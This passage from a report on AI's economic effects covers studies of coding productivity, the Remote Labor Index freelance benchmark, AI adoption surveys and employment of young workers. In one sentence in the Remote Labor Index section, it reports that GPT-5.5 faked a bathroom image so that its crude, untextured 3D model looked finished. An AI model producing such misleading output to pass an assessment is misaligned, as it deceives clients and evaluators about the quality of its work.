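Demirer and colleagues also looked at developers who adopted Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its launch. Their gains held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the growth in gains comes from better models rather than practice. In another study, by He and colleagues, output instead rose with each developer's accumulated use, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any model release.

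The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies have limits. By early 2026 only 36 developers in the company still worked without AI, so He and colleagues had few non-users for comparison. Their method also misses any improvement that reached everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues had only about a month of data after Opus 4.5. Whether the gains depend on models or on practice affects forecasts, because gains from a new model can spread as soon as it is released, while each firm needs time to build up gains from practice.

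### How much code AI writes at AI companies

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. At Google, AI wrote more than a quarter of new code in October 2024 (McKenna, 2024). That share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with engineers approving the results, according to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated*. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code said he had written no code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

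These shares depend on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders include experimental scripts in their figure of 90% or more, while the 80% covers only code that goes into the company's products and systems. When Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company's average for merged code was closer to 50%.

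The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what that engineer merged per day in 2024. Some of that remainder is machine-generated too, but AI's share can reach 80% even if people write as much code as before.

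Anthropic says the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was four times the output, which the company also considers somewhat too high. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it has a reason to publish impressive figures, but it also reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

Other firms can reach similar shares quickly. By the end of 2024, AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, so Google was not obviously ahead of everyone else. The company that He and colleagues studied reached 90% within a year of its order, but its output at most roughly doubled.

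Most employers may not see gains as large as Anthropic's. Its staff can use new models before customers do, and all of its code dates from 2021 or later. A bank's decades-old code is more like the older repositories in the study by He and colleagues, where adopting AI made little measurable difference.

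## Design, illustration, translation and writing: project tests and freelance markets

Nobody can check a logo or a translated brochure by running it, as developers often can with code, so evidence on creative work comes mostly from people's judgments of AI output and from records of whether clients still pay freelancers.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test AI agents on entire paid projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each project came with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the finished product. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they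 had 240, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, 3D modelling, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

AI agents worked from the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Three people compared each result with the freelancer's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as commissioned work. A result counted as a success only if it was at least as good as the freelancer's.

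At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). These made up 1.2% of the total price, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. About 46% of the agents' results were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better on sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports.

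### A sixfold rise in nine months

Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Some of the gain came from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer models also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Clients could use a similar setup, so the higher score is still relevant to them, but it exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

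As with the AI-drafted analyst's report, an unreliable attempt can be worthwhile if checking it costs little. If an AI has a 15.8% chance of completing a $200 project, an attempt is worthwhile when the computing and the client's checking cost less than about $32 in total. Clients could therefore start giving AI the first try long before it succeeds on most projects.

RLI scores can't easily be turned into the kind of forecast that METR's time horizons allow, because the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, whereas on software tasks it does. AI finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

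Human judges are also still needed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people's ratings of earlier models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that its 3D model was crude and untextured.

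RLI leaves out projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean AI could do a freelancer's whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same criticism of RLI and of OpenAI's GDPval. However, RLI is also unusually strict because it gives no credit for partly finished projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave partial credit on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design, and the two best models scored 65% on average.

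### Freelancers after ChatGPT and the image generators

Several studies compare freelance work that AI seemed able to do with work it seemed unable to do, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who is AI replacing?*, used about 1.2 million job posts from a large global platform, posted between July 2021 and July 2023. They also studied the image generators released in 2022. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 skill groups and used GPT-4o, with human checks, to label each group.

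Two other studies look at the freelancers themselves. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compares translators with construction designers. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises a study of Upwork by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing posts | Data entry, audio and video posts | −30% |
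| Demirci and colleagues | Graphic design posts | Same | −18% |
| Demirci and colleagues | 3D modelling posts | Same | −16% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for skills AI could replace | Posts for skills AI barely affects | −25% |
| *AI and Jobs* | Translators' earnings from translation | Construction designers | −30% |
| Brookings | Earnings of copy-editors, proofreaders and similar freelancers | Administrative work, data entry and video editing | −5% |

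These are relative changes, so they can look worse than the losses freelancers experienced. In the study by Teutloff and colleagues, posts for replaceable skills actually fell by 7%. The 25% gap arose mostly because posts for unaffected skills grew by roughly a quarter.

Demirci and colleagues may also have erred in the opposite direction by treating data entry as manual work that AI barely affects, which was questionable even in 2023. If AI also reduced demand for data entry, they underestimate its effect on writing.

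The 5% fall in earnings is much smaller than the other declines, partly because it measures something different. In Demirci and colleagues' data, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire, so posts can disappear without anyone losing work. Freelancers can also switch to other kinds of work. After ChatGPT came out, translation made up a smaller share of the jobs taken on by the translators in *AI and Jobs*, so their total earnings may have fallen by less than 30%.

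The averages combine similar jobs that fared very differently. Teutloff and colleagues find that job posts for writing companies' "About us" pages fell by 59% and those for translation between Western European languages by 23%, while posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Web developers earned more after ChatGPT's release, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

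### What has happened since

These studies end in 2023, when the models were far weaker. More recent figures are less rigorous because they lack a good comparison group, but they suggest that writing has continued to decline. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, give each category's share of Upwork posts:

| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
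|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writing also accounts for 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled. The simplest explanation is that many clients now write their own blog posts and product descriptions with ChatGPT. But the link between losing share on Upwork and being common in ChatGPT is loose. It held for 43 of the 63 categories, which either lost share and were relatively common in ChatGPT or gained share and were relatively rare there. Both companies have an interest in the report's conclusion that clients still need freelancers for finished products.

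Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that Upwork's market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026 and that beginners' projects fell by 29.3%. If the market shrank that much, the number of video and animation posts fell by about 6%, even though their share of all posts grew. In early 2026 Upwork's managers said that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less, which would include the median RLI project.

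AI can't explain all of the decline. Huxiu cites a count of 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 in which posts fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation, but also by 27% in IT and networking. The count has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the decline was a general slump on the platform.

Clients' spending records have similar problems. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the payments company where Stevens works, on firms that had hired freelancers online in early 2022. The share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms stopped using the marketplaces. But some would have stopped anyway, because a firm that paid for a logo in 2022 doesn't need a new one every year. The AI share also rose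 by over five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers.

Stevens estimates that for each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces, the firms most reliant on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI, and the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the time the firms' own staff spend writing prompts and checking results. If a marketing manager spends three hours making an image that a freelancer used to make, the firm has automated part of the work and moved the rest to the manager.

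### Stock images and online art

Stock-image sites sell ready-made pictures, so buyers can easily choose between AI and human-made images. In December 2022, one large site began to allow AI images as long as sellers labelled them, but kept them out of some categories. Goldberg and Lam studied this site in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), and the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) gives their latest estimates. In the categories that allowed AI images, compared with those that banned them, total sales rose by 82%, sales of human-made images fell by 28% and the number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29%.

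For every 100 sales in a category before the change, there were 182 afterward, of which 72 were of human-made images. AI images therefore made up about 60% of sales. Buyers gained a great deal, and much of the demand for AI images was new, but artists who did not use AI lost more than a quarter of their sales.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studies Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a major image generator came out, illustrators who did not mainly use AI posted significantly less, and viewers bookmarked their pictures less often. Comic artists cut back less, because the image generator had difficulty keeping a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

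### Do people prefer human work?

In blind tests, people often can't tell AI work from human work. In a 2024 study, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or by AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems more highly on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but they gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by AI. Most participants were not regular poetry readers, and they may have preferred the imitations because they were easier to understand.

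What people say in an experiment may not match what they buy. The stock-image site labelled every AI image, and they still took well over half of the sales in the affected categories. Buyers of stock images usually want a picture of an office or a beach and don't care who made it, but readers of a memoir probably do care, because they want to know about its author.

### Why some creative work will change faster

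AI seems to replace standardised, inexpensive work first. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) finds that freelancers with complex expertise are adapting better than those who sell standardised services. A client who needs a flyer may accept an adequate one if it is almost free. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model a market that splits into cheap AI work and high-quality human work, with little in between.

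The Upwork study that Brookings summarises complicates this, because freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. It attributes their larger losses to AI, which lets weaker freelancers produce nearly the same quality and so gives clients less reason to pay more for the best. Both findings may hold if the top freelancers on Upwork are in the middle of their profession as a whole, below the authors and illustrators whom clients hire by name.

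The need for revisions also protects some work from automation. A client may like a poster but want the woman in it to face the other way, and an AI that turns her may also change her face. About 15% of the agents' original RLI results had inconsistencies of this kind, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. This obstacle may not last long, because better tools could remove it.

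Copyright could also slow AI adoption. Goldberg told Stanford GSB that AI images appear to be substitutes for the human images used to train the models, which is relevant to artists' claims for compensation. If AI companies had to pay for training images, their prices might rise, though perhaps not by enough to bring clients back to human illustrators. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important. Without such proof, illustrators can't charge more for human-made work.

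### Why freelance markets react first, and how they can mislead

A client who starts using AI can stop posting freelance jobs without dismissing anyone. Salaried jobs adjust more slowly because they combine many tasks. If AI takes over a third of a staff designer's work, the employer still needs someone to do the rest, including attending meetings and managing clients. Freelance posts usually cover one well-defined piece of work, which makes them an early sign of what AI can replace.

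Freelance markets overstate what will happen to salaried workers, because the tasks that companies send to strangers on the internet are the easiest to separate from the rest of a job. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.3 million people worldwide worked full-time through online freelance platforms by 2020. Some freelance work also moves to the client's own staff instead of disappearing.

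Freelancers can also use AI to keep their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of these, 21 used AI for their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could make one in 15 minutes. Working that fast increases a freelancer's earnings only if enough clients want logos.

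Official data on American artists show much less damage than data from freelance platforms. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, also by Makridis, compares artistic occupations more and less exposed to AI, using data for 2017–2024. It finds little sign that earnings fell through 2023, and its results for employment are mixed. The platform data may overstate the problem, or salaried artists may feel the effects later.

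## How fast workers and firms are adopting AI

Records from freelance platforms leave out the salaried staff who do most cognitive work. Surveys include them, but estimates of AI use from American surveys in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Why the figures differ

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% said yes in the latest results, and more than 60% did in computing and publishing. The overall share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Results from before November 2025 aren't comparable because the Bureau then asked only about AI in "producing goods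 or services", so a firm that used it only for its accounts could truthfully say no.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure for December 2025, when 18% of firms used AI, with a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. That survey found in November 2025 that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that use AI. Allen attributes much of the gap to company size. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. For example, if one firm with 900 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does.

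Firm size explains only part of the gap. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%. The other 46 points must come from differences in whom the two surveys ask and how they ask. Executives may count any use anywhere in the company, and Allen suggests they now feel some pressure to report it. Businesses answering the Census Bureau may mention only substantial use, and about a tenth say they don't know.

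Surveys of workers also produce different estimates. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, run quarterly by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, said they used it for their job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives a higher figure, 55%. The Bureau asked about 11 separate tasks, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, and it also counted older kinds of AI such as voice recognition.

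In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counted only people who used AI at least once a month.

| Survey | What counts as use | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | Generative AI on the job | 25% |
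| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | AI for work, at least monthly | 45% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | AI at work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | AI for any of 11 work tasks | 55% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | AI every day in the last week | 13% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | AI at work, daily | 16% |

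The surveys agree much better on daily use, perhaps because people remember a daily habit more reliably than an occasional one. The broadest measures are the least informative about work. An industry lobby group's survey found that 75% of American adults had used generative AI at some point (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*), but that includes people who used it only once, outside work.

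Changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows use rising from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, or about seven points a year. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* then reports 40.5% for August from the same survey. The series also dipped in late 2024 and recovered, so one lower reading is not much evidence that adoption has peaked. Between February (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026) and the third quarter of 2026, Gallup's figure for any use rose only from 50% to 53%, while daily use rose from 13% to 16%. On Gallup's numbers, most of the recent growth has come from people using AI more often.

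### Hours, savings and profits

In August 2026, American workers spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 2.1% of their hours, according to Harvard's tracker. For the 40.5% who used it, that averages about five hours of AI use and two hours saved in a 40-hour week. Few people are close to this average. Lazer and colleagues find that the 9% of workers who say they save eight hours or more a week account for over half of all hours saved, while 55% of workers don't use AI regularly.

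If the work done with AI took 5.3% of hours and would have taken another 2.1% of all hours without it, AI now helps with roughly 7% of all work. In the cautious growth scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 4% of work in 2030, and in their middle scenario 12%. If workers' own estimates are right, AI use is already broader than in the cautious scenario for 2030, while the time saved per use is close to that scenario's value.

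Workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Time saved also doesn't necessarily turn into output. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed Korean workers, 52% of whom used generative AI for work. It cut working time by 3.8%, but workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, because they mostly used the saved time for leisure during the working day.

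Businesses report little effect so far. In February 2026 Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and colleagues published a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the summary in The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Models were much weaker for a long part of those three years, so the survey is poor evidence about the effects of current models. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than a year earlier. A company can gain from AI without raising its profit if competitors gain as much and prices fall.

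### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Access to generative AI has spread faster than access to earlier office technologies. According to Harvard's tracker, it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. This fits the earlier figure that almost half of workers used a keyboard in 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC came out, since ChatGPT was three and a half years old in May 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that AI has also spread faster than the internet did.

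The comparison favours AI because AI costs so little to try. An employer in 1993 had to buy a computer for each worker, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot for free. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) find from card records that only 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. The figure excludes subscriptions paid for by employers, but it suggests that most people can still do without AI.

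The ranking might reverse if we compared hours of use. A typist with a word processor in 1993 may have used it for most of the day, whereas the average AI user spends about an eighth of the week using AI. Settling this would require comparable records of hours spent on early PCs.

A third way to measure adoption is by how widely AI is used across tasks and business functions. Equitable Growth, a research centre, describes the latest results of the Real-Time Population Survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The survey asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who do them, and that share is no higher than 70% for any task. Similarly, Bonney and colleagues find that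 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

### Helping with tasks or taking them over

Several AI companies have published analyses of what people ask their models to do, based on usage logs. In the first large study of conversations with Claude, Handa and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic classed 57% as augmentation, in which the person works through a task with the model, and 43% as automation, in which the person hands the task over. By September 2025, Anthropic put automation at 49% and augmentation at 47%. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, 77% of use was automation.

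Logs have two weaknesses as evidence about jobs. The analyst sees the conversation but not what happens next, so an email that Claude writes in one go counts as automation even if the user then rewrites it. The analyst also usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that OpenAI's researchers classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a brief, for example, may be counted as editing documents when the task is preparing legal documents. Exposure measures built from logs, such as Anthropic's "observed exposure", may therefore misidentify the occupations that use AI most.

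Workers describe less automation than the logs suggest. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. AI did most or all of the work for 10% of people who design software and for fewer than 7% of people who do each of the other tasks. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. Even so, 20% of workers said AI now handles all or nearly all of some task that their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Bonney and colleagues find that, among firms that use AI, 66% use it only to augment workers.

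Usage logs and worker surveys both give incomplete evidence. The heaviest users produce most of the conversations in the logs, so the logs exaggerate how far automation has gone for the typical worker. Surveys of workers miss automation that no worker is there to report, such as a program that answers customers' emails on its own. Bonney and colleagues found a hint of this. Firms that use AI in more of their functions were more likely to report that it had reduced employment, but workers' use of AI for tasks made no significant difference after accounting for the number of functions.

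### The argument that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting those products used across the economy. A new model can arrive in months, but they expect widespread use to take decades.

In some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as medicine, mistakes can do serious harm, so adoption comes only after extensive checking. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the medical-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was useless.

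Organisations also have to change how they work before they benefit from a technology, as American factories did when they rebuilt around electric motors. Laws, professional rules and public institutions change even more slowly. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new drugs, where AI may well find promising molecules faster but clinical trials take years.

Kapoor and colleagues are less pessimistic about speed in that essay than people who cite them often assume. They call AI transformative. They start with a bottleneck such as clinical trials and ask whether testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation. A country that reformed its institutions could therefore adopt AI faster than one that did not.

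The worker survey gives this view some strong support. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, use AI, although exposure scores predict 61%. Adoption is also low among people who do the same task, and if some analysts find AI useful for a report while others on similar work never use it, the model's ability can't be the only thing holding it back. Part of the difference may come from the work itself, since two reports can be very different, but Equitable Growth also finds that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so use should deepen as more workers gain experience.

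### Reasons to expect faster change

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI needs no new wiring, and a better model can replace an older one overnight. Access to AI has indeed spread quickly so far but, as with factory motors, faster access does not shorten the redesign of work that follows.

A stronger reply is that firms would not need to reorganize to use a sufficiently capable AI agent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". Companies could take on such an agent as they do a contractor, by granting access to some files, explaining the job and checking the result. Aschenbrenner expected these agents to arrive while firms were still struggling to integrate weaker systems, so the economic effect could be sudden. If so, we can infer little about later years from today's shallow adoption.

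This requires agents to be more reliable than they have been so far on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index or in OpenAI's own research work. An agent also can't be sued or lose a licence, which matters in law and medicine. Still, one in five workers are on teams that have moved a task from a person to AI, which is a small version of what Aschenbrenner described.

AI might also do the reorganising, since much of the work of adopting a technology is cognitive, such as connecting old databases, writing down procedures and training staff. The software company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its extra code by having AI review most of it, but that company controlled every step of its process. A hospital can have AI redraft its procedures in a day and still wait months for doctors, insurers and regulators to accept them.

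So far the data support the critics on access and Narayanan and Kapoor on depth. Adoption is growing steadily, with no sign yet of a jump, and firms have become less prone to overestimate their own progress. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Lichtenberg reports that the latest share is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses had predicted six months earlier, and that 28.2% expect to be using AI six months from now.

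Forecasts of the time AI will save depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or linear. In Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of all work hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. It will reach 10% in 2031 if it keeps growing by a third each year, but not until about 2040 if it keeps growing by about half a point each year. Five quarterly figures are too few to distinguish the two patterns, and the August 2025 figure of 2.1% fits neither.

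## Employment, wages and productivity since 2022

American workers report that AI saves them about 2% of their hours. If they are right, it should not yet have changed total employment much, and it doesn't seem to have. Even the researchers who report the largest effects find no widespread loss of jobs. Economists disagree mainly about AI's effect on people in their early twenties, whose first office jobs often consist of research, drafting and routine coding.

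### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths using GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers for every 100 at the start, rather than 110). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

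An earlier version of the paper, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a relative fall of 16%. That figure adjusted for changes at each firm, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the firm-adjusted estimates still show a relative fall but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

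Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths, and the gap for that group was 21 percentage points.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers who already had jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth.

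The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's logs to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not clearly in the second, and the link with automation weakened steadily with age. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce it. But logs are a poor guide to users' occupations, and a similar comparison using public data gives imprecise estimates in the same direction.

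Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker, uses data on employers and their workers to compare industries instead of occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped almost immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the workforce it was measured against was smaller.

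The timing of the hiring slowdown casts doubt on the idea that AI was already doing the work. Few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, or for other reasons.

A third estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005–2019 trend (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

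The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence than the 1.5 million because it is a count and doesn't depend on an estimate of where the old trend would have led. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

### What happened to new graduates

Studies of occupations miss graduates who never enter the occupation they trained for. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper that Tucker co-wrote, avoids this by linking graduates' records, including their majors, to their later employment and earnings in any industry. It scores each major by the jobs its graduates used to take and compares successive graduating classes.

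After ChatGPT's release, graduates from the most AI-exposed tenth of majors became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after they graduated, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) attributes about half of the earnings loss to lower earnings within the industries that hired them and the other half to moves into different industries, mainly lower-paying ones such as restaurants and shops. The gaps shrink as graduates gain experience but don't close within the period studied.

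Gioino notes that a 13% fall is about what economists would expect from graduating into a severe recession, though there was no recession. But Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that the most exposed group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT. Hill thinks AI is increasingly likely to be part of the cause, though the study can't show how large a part.

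Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among 22–25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. June, July and August matter most because new graduates start looking for work then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 did not rise significantly compared with the previous four years, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by almost two points but did not produce a jump either.

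The two results are compatible. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate misses much of the damage that the Census paper measures. Fairlie and Wu also look at all graduates. If the most exposed majors account for about a tenth of them, a five-point fall in that group's employment rate lowers the overall rate by half a point, which is hard to detect in a household survey. And if the damage began in 2023, comparing summer 2026 with the summers just before it would show little change.

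Other figures suggest a slow deterioration. Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. Gioino reports that in the second quarter, 42% of recent graduates had jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that this share has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than it was for people who graduated after the 2008–2009 recession.

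The supply of young workers may soon complicate these comparisons. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. When these smaller classes graduate, the number of young programmers could fall even if employers want as many as before.

### Studies that find little or no effect

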